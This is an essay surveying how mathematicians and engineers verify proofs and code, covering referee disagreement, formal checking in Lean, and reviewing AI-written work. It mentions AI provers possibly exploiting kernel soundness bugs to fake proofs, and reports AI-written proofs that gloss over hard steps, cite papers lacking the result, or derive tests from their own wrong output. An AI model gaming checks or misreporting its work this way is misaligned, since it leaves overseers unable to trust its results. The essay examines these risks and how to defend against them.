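The mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three proofs. In a larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether one argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Mathematicians who rejected it were more confident in their verdict than those who accepted it.

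Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, had 94 mathematicians judge five arguments and got a more reassuring result. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) summarise the votes. More than 98% agreed about three of the arguments, accepting the two typical proofs and rejecting one that relied only on examples. But 62% accepted a proof that used a computer, and 39% accepted one that relied on a picture. The mathematicians regarded these two as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

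A split vote could mean that some readers missed an error that others saw, or that everyone saw the same thing and disagreed about whether it mattered. If missed errors were the main reason, people who had accepted the argument should change their minds once someone pointed out the problem. Inglis and colleagues gave people who had accepted it a reason that other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it, and most kept to their verdict. Some may have been stubborn, but the result fits a difference in standards better than an oversight.

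The proof with a true but unexplained key step shows how readers can agree about every mathematical fact and still vote differently. The claim is that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The proof writes n² as n times n and goes straight from 3 dividing that product to 3 dividing n. This step follows from a standard theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. Readers who think the theorem can be assumed will accept the proof, while those who think the point of the exercise is to prove that theorem will reject it. One mathematician complained that another of the proofs, about an integral, didn't make its definitions clear, but bet that it worked.

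How much detail mathematicians expect in a proof also depends on who wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (2021), nine mathematicians read short proofs that omitted some steps. Most accepted them when told that a colleague had written them for a lecture, but were more critical of the same proofs when told that a student had written them. These judgments can be consistent, since a lecturer may leave a gap for the class to fill, while a student has to show that they can fill it. But one participant admitted to assuming that the colleague's version would be correct when reading it.

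So most of the measured disagreement seems to be about gaps, and experts can be expected to agree when a short, conventional proof contains a definite mistake. It would be better to ask readers separately whether any statement is false and whether any step is missing that they couldn't easily supply, because a single vote on validity mixes the two answers. The difference in confidence may arise because a reader who rejects a proof can usually point to a problem, while one who accepts it has only failed to find one.

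### What the Kepler referees could vouch for

Short proofs give little idea of how well experts can check the most demanding ones. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs. The proof combined a long text with computer calculations that originally took about 2,000 hours (Hales 2013, *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*). The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, assigned it to a panel of twelve referees.

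The panel worked for about four years and ran a seminar on the proof. Its members checked many statements, some of which took weeks, and found each one held. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct, but that they couldn't certify all the computer calculations. They had also run out of energy to continue. They could vouch for the strategy and the statements they had checked, but not for the whole proof.

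The 99% was an expert judgment, not a calculation. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and referees check 200 at random. 80% of the time, every step they check will be right and they will miss the error. Good referees do better because they choose the steps where an error is most likely, so their confidence depends on how well they can guess where errors would be. Hales and a large team later removed the doubt with a formal proof checked by computer.

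Readers can sometimes check a result that took heavy computation to find. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a fifth power can't be the sum of four positive fifth powers. In 1966 a computer search found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, which anyone can confirm by hand. The Kepler calculations produced no such short result, and neither did another computation that Hales describes, in which Clement Lam used about 2,000 hours of supercomputer time to rule out a certain geometric structure. Lam declined to call the result a proof because programming mistakes are so easy to make.

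### Errors that get into print

Few papers get nearly as much attention as the Kepler proof did. According to Greiffenhagen, a mathematics paper often has only one referee, who typically reads the key places and anything that looks suspicious rather than every line. Referees take the author's record into account, and editors hold the author primarily responsible for correctness. In an earlier survey that Greiffenhagen cites, only half of 13 editors expected referees to check all the details of a proof. Referees seldom find a plain mistake. More often they find a passage they can't follow and ask the author to fill the gap, which the author usually can.

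Nobody knows how many errors end up in published proofs. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a list of 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, but a list of errors that people have found can't show what share of papers contain one. The often-repeated figure that half of all published papers are flawed comes from an editor's partly joking remark. Some errors go unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood showed that the proof was flawed.

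AI has made it possible to search large numbers of papers for errors. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an AI system over tens of thousands of papers from arXiv, a server where mathematicians post papers, often before refereeing. The system flagged errors in 11.4% of the papers on dynamical systems and 9.6% of those on numerical analysis. These percentages count the AI's flags, not errors that human readers have confirmed. The system also flagged seven papers by Euler, but for four of them it recorded its own attempt at the mathematics as wrong. Rivin's paper gives the error rate for category theory as 0% in some places and 6.1% in others.

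Some such flags turn out to be false when people check them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed the errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs. The judge had flagged a missing case because the human proof covered it, but the proposition didn't require that case. The experts ruled that the AI's proofs were correct. Rivin's percentages could therefore be too high, or too low if the system also missed errors, and we can't infer from them how often human referees fail.

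### Experts grading AI-written proofs

In 2025 the best-known gradings of AI proofs involved competition problems. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's solutions to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and they agreed unanimously on each score. The final scores don't show how much the markers differed at first. Competition problems have known solutions of a few pages, so marking them is easier than refereeing research.

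First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has since organised something closer to journal refereeing. Its first batch of ten research problems, in February 2026, had no formal grading. For the second batch, the project recruited 30 experts to referee 39 solutions by four AI systems to ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). At least two experts read each solution, which was labelled with an animal's name instead of the system's. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. Either of the first two ratings counted as a pass.

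Abouzaid and colleagues told referees to class an error as minor, rather than major, if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction. A wrong sign can therefore be minor in one proof and major in another, depending on what else in the proof relies on it. Referees also had to give at least "minor revisions" to any correct and comprehensible solution, however badly written, which kept complaints about style separate from complaints about correctness.

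For seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned a pass. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new method that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry.

The third batch, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. Scores ran from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank page or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. The rule penalizes a system for the time experts spend reading a bad proof. One system, Siege, left five problems blank. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists nine correct solutions for the best system, ProofCouncil, and seven for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Solutions that scored 0.5 or above counted as correct, so some of these may contain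 small errors. Because the problems and scoring were new, comparing these results with June's cannot show whether the systems improved.

The best available clue to how far the referees agreed comes from *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which used second-batch solutions to test AI graders. To get reliable verdicts, it excluded one system's solutions, each of which contained many errors, and kept only those on which the referees agreed. They agreed on 16 of the remaining 30 or so, of which 13 were flawed and three correct. Agreement would probably have been higher with the excluded solutions, because referees would most easily have agreed to reject those. Some of the remaining disagreements may have concerned how serious a gap was, as in the studies of short proofs.

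AI-written proofs also lack some of the signs that referees use to decide where to look. A referee can grow suspicious of a human author who often publishes sloppy work. When a trusted specialist writes that a step follows from "standard arguments", the referee has some reason to believe the specialist has worked through it. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, AI solutions tended to set out routine parts in meticulous detail while passing over the hardest steps. Some said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that don't contain the result. Several closely followed the wording of a published paper by the problem's author without citing it.

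*RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes such proofs as "locally convincing yet globally incomplete". Each passage reads well, but a key lemma, a smaller result on which the main one depends, has no proof. Ordinary readers of AI explanations were worst at noticing omissions like this. Careful routine work probably makes the omission harder to spot, because in a human's paper such work suggests that the author was equally careful with the difficult part.

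No study has measured how much polished writing hinders expert readers in finding flaws in a proof. Researchers could give referees the same flawed proof in a rough version and a polished one, and compare how often they find the flaw. They could also vary whether referees believe a person or an AI wrote it, since the First Proof referees knew that every solution came from an AI and may have read more suspiciously than they would read a colleague's proof. Meanwhile, a referee of an AI-written proof can start with the step that looks hardest, ask for a full argument for any step described as standard, and open each cited paper to check that it contains the cited result.

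## Checking a proof by computer and reading its statement

The Kepler referees ran out of energy before they could certify every calculation. A proof assistant can check every step of a proof, however long, once someone has written the proof in a formal language. Hales's team needed more than ten years to do that for the Kepler proof, but AI models can now do most of the writing. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes how he and a co-author formalized two of their research papers in Lean within a month. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, partly because of Mathlib, its shared library of over two million lines of definitions and proofs. People still have to make sure that the computer checked the right theorem.

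### Definitions, statement, proof and kernel

A short piece of Lean shows the parts of a formal proof:

```
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n (ℕ is the set of natural numbers) as even if n = 2k for some k. The statement comes next and ends at the second ":=". It means that if m and n are even, then so is m + n. The last three lines prove this by writing m as 2a and n as 2b, then giving a + b as the number whose double is m + n. "omega" calls a procedure that does the remaining algebra.

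Lean expands this text into a proof with every step spelled out and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each step. If the proof above gave a × b instead of a + b, Lean would report an error. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Subramanian (2026) describes Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, so a badly flawed AI can still produce a proof that people have good reason to accept.

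The kernel checks logic and calculation in the same way. It would reject the wrong sign in the earlier proof that x² − 6x + 8 is always positive, and the false, unjustified claim about prime factors in the earlier proof about primes. A person doesn't need to check the structure of a formal proof's steps separately, because the kernel checks both structure and detail.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

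Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. Apart from the names of the variables, Buzzard's Lean version reads:

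```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is properly formed, but a proof of it would fail to compile. Requiring x, y and z to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

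This kind of slip does little harm once somebody tries to prove the statement, because the attempt will fail. A slip that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof can still succeed. Suppose the writer had added the condition that x is less than 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement would be true simply because no case meets its conditions, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A formal proof therefore protects readers from accidentally false statements, but they still need to check whether a true statement is too weak.

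Both slips are in the details. A reader who recognises the equation and the condition on n has understood the structure but could approve either version. So people who use proof assistants still have to check details that they can easily overlook, as well as the structure.

### Four questions for a Lean proof

Buzzard lists four questions that people should answer before trusting a theorem on the basis of a Lean check, particularly if an AI wrote the code. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, along with code written to trick the reader.

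The first question is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Someone who knows both the subject and Lean has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. Definitions in Mathlib need less attention because experts have already reviewed them. Trying extreme cases such as 0, 1 and the empty set also helps. Buzzard says this question is usually easy for a Lean expert. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check his own papers confidently, though authors have the advantage of knowing what they meant.

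No tool alone can settle whether a formal statement matches an informal one. A program can compare two statements only if both are formal, so it would need a formal version of the informal one, and somebody would have to check that version first. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, trace this argument back to the philosopher James Fetzer and conclude that the chain of checks has to end in unaided human judgment. It does have to end in judgment of some kind, but an AI reviewer can judge too, or can point out problems for a person to consider.

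The next step is to check that the code compiles. Anyone with a large enough computer can do this, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can't damage anything else. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's formalisation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines of Lean, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

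The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated, since code can compile without doing so. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and a file can add an axiom, which is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. Imported code could also change what a familiar term means, so that Lean checks a different statement from the one the reader sees.

Lean's documentation describes a tool called comparator that guards against this. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file and lists the axioms to allow, normally just Lean's three standard ones. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, out of reach of any malicious code. It then replays the proof in the kernel and checks that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file.

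Finally, the code might exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel. Checking the proof with other, independently written kernels can reveal this, since a trick that works on one kernel will probably fail on another. Comparator has a "paranoid" mode that runs several kernels.

A proof can pass every machine check even when the answer to the first question is no. *The Footprint Moved* reports the results of applying the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind the claims on Artificial Wasteland, a website written by an AI model. Two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean. After they were repaired, six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files prove. AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed others.

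### OpenAI's October release

A paper can come with Lean code and still leave open whether a kernel has accepted its proof and what that proof states. Both questions matter for OpenAI's 722 math papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. With that many failed attempts, some proofs that look successful may be undetected failures.

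Buzzard reports in his Xena Project post that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or roughly one in eight, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The presence of Lean code therefore doesn't show that Lean has confirmed a paper's main result.

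A "formalised" label can also refer to a narrower theorem than the main one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) tabulates 38 groups of OpenAI's results, 19 of which were originally labelled as having a formal version of the main theorem. For one of the 19, that version covered only a symmetric special case. OpenAI supplied code for the general case, but nobody had compiled it for the table. When Buzzard wrote in November, people had yet to answer all four questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect that any would fail.

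The three papers that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction from it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean would have rejected the equation with the wrong sign. Still, the withdrawals are poor evidence that the formalised papers are more reliable. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and more than half of the papers had no code, so an error in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one without code.

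### When the statement is hard to read

Experts miss mistakes in formal statements even when they look for them. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing formal statements by hand for the main results of 50 recent papers. Mathematicians with Lean experience then reviewed each statement in depth, looking for wrong edge cases and missing assumptions. AI reviewers later audited the statements and found mistakes in 11 of the 50.

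So at least 22% of the statements were still wrong after expert review. Browning and colleagues don't report how many mistakes the human reviewers had already caught, so we can't calculate a detection rate. But the 22% figure is hard to reconcile with the view that a Lean expert can usually answer the first question easily, at least for research mathematics. As of October 2, nobody had found another mistake since the statements were released in August, and Lean had accepted proofs of 40 of them. Those proofs rule out any mistake that would have made one of the 40 false.

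The AI reviewers also found that seven of the published papers omitted assumptions without which their theorems, as printed, were false. In one paper, an inequality bounds a positive probability by an expression containing the logarithm of a certain size. When that size is 1, the logarithm is 0, and the inequality would require a positive number to be at most 0. This is the same sort of slip as forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Referees probably missed the omission because experts in the field would rule out such a case without thinking about it. Browning and colleagues call nearly all of the slips trivial.

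Statements become much harder to read when Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. The table shows what a reader has to check to understand the formal statement in each of four cases. The figures for Connes's conjecture come from Kallel and El Louadi, and those in the last two rows from the Xena Project post.

| Formal statement | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A statement already in Mathlib |
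| Counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture | 223 lines, with 22 new definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | More than 10,000 lines |

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. Their classification is a theorem that lists them all, including the sporadic groups, which belong to none of the general families. Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups. In 2026 a system built by the company Axiom proved the classification in Lean, using definitions from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those definitions.

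Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that the list is complete. If a faulty definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a proof does not rule out a definition so loose that it admits extra groups, because extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove.

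Even a short statement can require expertise that few readers have. Kallel and El Louadi found that in the ten results OpenAI published in August 2026, the statements made up only 0.26% of the Lean text but introduced 218 definitions of their own instead of relying on Mathlib's. The 223 lines on Connes's conjecture, which concerns groups and the algebras built from them, would take an afternoon to read, but only a specialist who is also fluent in Lean could judge whether they match what Connes meant. OpenAI's records list only AI agents as reviewers.

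A critic disputed the Connes result, claiming that the groups in the counterexample fail a condition the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes this condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups meet it, because it wouldn't have accepted the proof otherwise. Kallel and El Louadi still say that an auditor would have to go through the supporting lemmas, which seems necessary only if the kernel is faulty. An expert's time would be better spent checking another definition they mention, which may cover too narrow a class of objects.

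Even in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, the statement proved may not be the intended one. The proof shows that spheres can fill at most a fraction π/√18 + c/r of a ball of radius r, where π/√18 is about 74.05% and c is a constant. In the formal statement, c may differ between arrangements of spheres. Kallel and El Louadi, citing an observation by Scharf, say the intended statement needs a single c for all arrangements. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every arrangement" and "there is a constant".

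This difference in order doesn't matter for the familiar conjecture about infinite space. For any given arrangement, c stays fixed as r grows, so c/r shrinks towards 0 and the bound approaches 74.05%. The order would matter to someone who wanted a single bound that holds for every arrangement in a ball of a given size.

### The Riemann hypothesis and bugs in checkers

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from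 its expected value. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, about eight times the size of Mathlib, with no accompanying paper.

By the next day, people had answered all four of Buzzard's questions, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a second kernel separately checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

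The most serious bug these programs can have is a soundness bug, which lets a kernel accept a proof of something false. Lean's official kernel had one in 2026. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a single soundness bug could in principle allow a fake proof of any theorem. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found many bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers that year because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might quietly exploit a bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent try this without being told to.

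One reply is to use more checkers. Lean's developers now encourage people to write their own, and Breitner counts 36. Different checkers could still share a mistake if their developers misunderstood the same rule or if the rules were flawed. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

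The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem. The objection is right that no single program deserves complete trust, but anyone who doubts the result on these grounds must suppose that con-leche and all the other checkers failed on the same proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) makes the same point. Human refereeing offers no comparable safeguard.

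### When the formal proof differs from the written one

A kernel's approval of a formal proof shows that the theorem is true, but not that the paper's argument is right, even if an AI produced the formal proof from the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write their argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

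Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma limits how sharply a function can vary, given limits on how sharply its input varies. The paper's version requires bounds on four more derivatives (successive rates of change) of the input than it gives for the output. The Lean version requires five more, which makes it weaker. The calculations also differ, since the paper adds up terms that shrink with the third power of a frequency and the Lean code uses the fourth power.

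Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's lemma is false, and they accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct. The formal proof evidently needs only the weaker lemma. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative version elsewhere, because Lean hasn't checked it. So Bastounis and colleagues are right that the written proof needs the same refereeing as any other.

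They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a given program will ever stop. This rules out a program that translates every text correctly. A particular lemma can still be easy to compare with its translation, as it was when Bastounis and colleagues saw the difference between four and five.

The remedy is to formalise the argument piece by piece and compare each piece with the original paper. The checklist in *AIProver* (2026) requires every intermediate lemma in the original paper to appear in the Lean proof, and the main proof to use the lemmas in the same places. It also requires the Lean proof to follow the same method, such as the same division into cases, and to add no assumptions. The pipeline in *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each Lean statement to its counterpart in the original paper and lists every condition it had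 to add, so that the author can confirm each one.

Checking a proof in smaller pieces helps because a powerful AI prover may reach a lemma's conclusion by another route and miss an error in the written steps. *FaithSieve* (2026) warns of this, and counts a formal result as strong evidence about a written step only if it covers the same step and has the same meaning.

*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) comes close to meeting this standard. AI agents wrote its proofs and formalised every numbered step of the paper's own argument. Its code repository lists where the formal statements differ from the text. The author checked the main definitions and statements in Lean. A referee of such a paper can spend less time on algebra and more on checking whether each formal step matches the text.

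### Proofs that people have yet to understand

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because of a social process. As Kallel and El Louadi summarise the argument, people read a proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. In this view, formal verifications are too long and dull for anyone to read, so they never go through this process and can't earn the same trust.

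Kallel and El Louadi see support for this in two of OpenAI's results from 2026. In May, the company announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. Five mathematicians published a short version in their own words the same day, and the result gained acceptance within weeks. The August counterexample to Connes's conjecture came with a Lean proof but was still in dispute four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that free machine checking moves the work of verification to the few experts who can judge what a statement means, rather than reducing it.

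The Riemann proof, which appeared after these cases, suggests instead that trust in a formal proof may depend more on definitions people already share than on an argument they can read. The Lean community certified the proof within a day, even though it had no readable version. Its statement was already in Mathlib, whereas the Connes statement came with 22 definitions of its own. The comparison is imperfect because the Riemann hypothesis also attracted far more attention.

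A social process took place in November too. Experts had vetted the statement in advance, people wrote competing checkers and looked for bugs in them, and dozens of volunteers repeated the compilation. The people involved examined the definitions and the checking programs, which are much shorter than the proof and also serve for every other proof.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't consider himself to know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Anyone can rerun Lean's kernel, so its authority is easier to test than a famous mathematician's. But a person who reruns it learns only that the theorem holds, and Friedman is right that mathematicians want to know why.

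People could read the statements of the theorems in the Riemann proof, but at first they could not read how the code proved them. The statements were short, and Alpöge added a four-page note. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. On November 25, a group at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions, one of about 76,000 lines and one of 300,000 lines that was meant to be readable. According to Rubinstein, all six kernels in comparator's paranoid mode accepted the shorter edition.

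Rubinstein has also used several AI models to write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide derives the hypothesis from thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright. A mathematician who works through it can therefore follow part of the proof, but has to rely on Lean for the rest.

Turning a Lean proof into a paper takes more than shortening and reformatting the code. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), which presents a result that an AI proved in Lean, explains why. Lean code spells out routine details that human readers would rather skip, and it doesn't show which ideas matter. The people writing the paper have to work out those ideas themselves before they can explain them.

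A proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day that Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another expert, had already spent months on the draft. Readers using AI models alerted Vakil to problems in the draft about eight hours after he posted it, according to Torres.

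## Reviewing and testing code

A programmer can run a program, which gives evidence that readers of an informal proof don't have. But a run shows only what the program did with one input, not what it will do with others or whether the result was what anybody wanted. To judge the result, somebody has to supply a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. Like the formal statement of a theorem, a specification can be wrong or incomplete.

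On most software teams, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed. A test suite runs the changed program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Static analysis tools search the code, without running it, for patterns such as unused variables or known security mistakes. Then a colleague reads the change and comments on it before the team merges it into the shared code.

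With AI-written code, it makes sense to settle the specification first, then run the tests and static analysis, and then read the code for problems those tools can't detect. A reviewer who starts by reading will spend time finding faults the tools would have caught, and will have to guess what the code is for.

### One function with three faults

Suppose a library asks an AI for a function that adds up what a reader owes for late books and films. The policy is that an item can be up to three days late for free, and after that the fine is 50 cents for each day beyond the third. The AI writes this in Python:

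```
def total_fine(books, films):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(books) - 1):
        if books[i] > 3:
            total += 50 * books[i]
    for i in range(len(films) - 1):
        if films[i] > 3:
            total += 50 * films[i]
    return total
```

The inputs list how many days late each item is, and the result is in cents. Both loops have an off-by-one error that stops them one item early, so the function ignores the last book and the last film. The function also applies the wrong business rule. When an item is ten days late, it charges for all ten days, but the policy is to charge for only seven. The second loop needlessly repeats the first, since books and films have the same terms.

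The library can settle what the code should do by writing down a few cases and the correct fee for each before anyone reads the code. For example, the fee for one book should be $3.50 if it is ten days late and nothing if it is three days late. Writing these cases also raises questions that the policy leaves open and no tool can answer, such as whether to count days when the library is closed.

The first case fails immediately when run as a test, because the function skips the only book and returns 0. Once somebody corrects the loops, the function returns 500 instead of 350, so the same case also exposes the wrong rule.

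Tests based on the code are much weaker. Suppose the AI tries its function on two books, one ten days late and one on time, gets 500, and records that as the expected answer. The test will pass despite all three faults, because the skipped book owed nothing and the expected answer came from the wrong rule.

Some tests don't need an expected answer. The order of the books shouldn't affect the fine, but the function returns 500 when the late book comes first and 0 when it comes last. Someone who has never seen the policy can detect the off-by-one error by comparing these results. They can't detect the wrong rule this way, because it gives the same fine in either order once the loops are correct.

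| Check | Off-by-one error | Wrong rule | Repeated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test based on the policy | Found | Found | Missed |
| Test based on the code's own output | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Swapping the order of the books | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Static analysis for repeated code | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Reader without the policy | May find | Has no way to know | May find |
| Reader with the policy | May find | May find | May find |

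No test can find the repeated loop, because removing it wouldn't change any result. It still matters, since anyone who corrects one loop has to remember to correct the other. A tool can point out the repetition, but a person has to decide whether it is needless. If the library plans to charge more for films next year, two loops may be reasonable. Otherwise, one line can replace the body of the function:

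```
return sum(50 * max(0, days - 3) for days in books + films)
```

This version goes through the items themselves instead of counting positions, so there is no final position to get wrong.

A reader without the policy can't find the wrong rule, because a real library might well charge for all ten days. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, ran small experiments on such faults. One function estimated interest rates by a method that bond markets don't use, and an AI reviewer missed this in all five attempts. In an earlier run, each function's description stated the correct convention, but Zietsman removed them after realising that they gave the reviewer a specification to check against.

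Tests based on the specifications caught every planted fault, but Zietsman knew where the faults were and aimed the tests at them, so that result shows little about how well such tests work in practice. The argument for the order of work doesn't depend on that result, because a reviewer who has only the code can compare it only with itself and with what they already know. Tests based on a specification also remain useful after the review. If an AI later tidies the function and deletes a condition that looked unnecessary, the test for that condition will fail.

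### Tests can be wrong in both directions

A test suite gives the same result every time, but that result may be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which models add features to real software and must pass hidden tests. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

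Some of the tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they raised false alarms by rejecting working code. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. Some task descriptions suggested the wrong behaviour or left out a requirement that the tests enforced.

An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and classed 249 as broken. The engineers objected more often that the tests checked too little, which they considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the rest of the benchmark may contain more broken ones.

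OpenAI says part of the problem is that programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change, but the benchmark used them to judge any solution to the same issue. A company can make the same mistake if it uses its old tests to check a program that an AI has rewritten. When a test fails, somebody has to consult the specification to work out whether the code or the test is wrong.

### Do maintainers accept code that passes?

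In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared test results with the judgment of maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code. It used SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of 500 problems that users had reported in open-source projects. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes, for three of those projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. For its main comparison, METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, and used the maintainers' reviews only for patches that passed.

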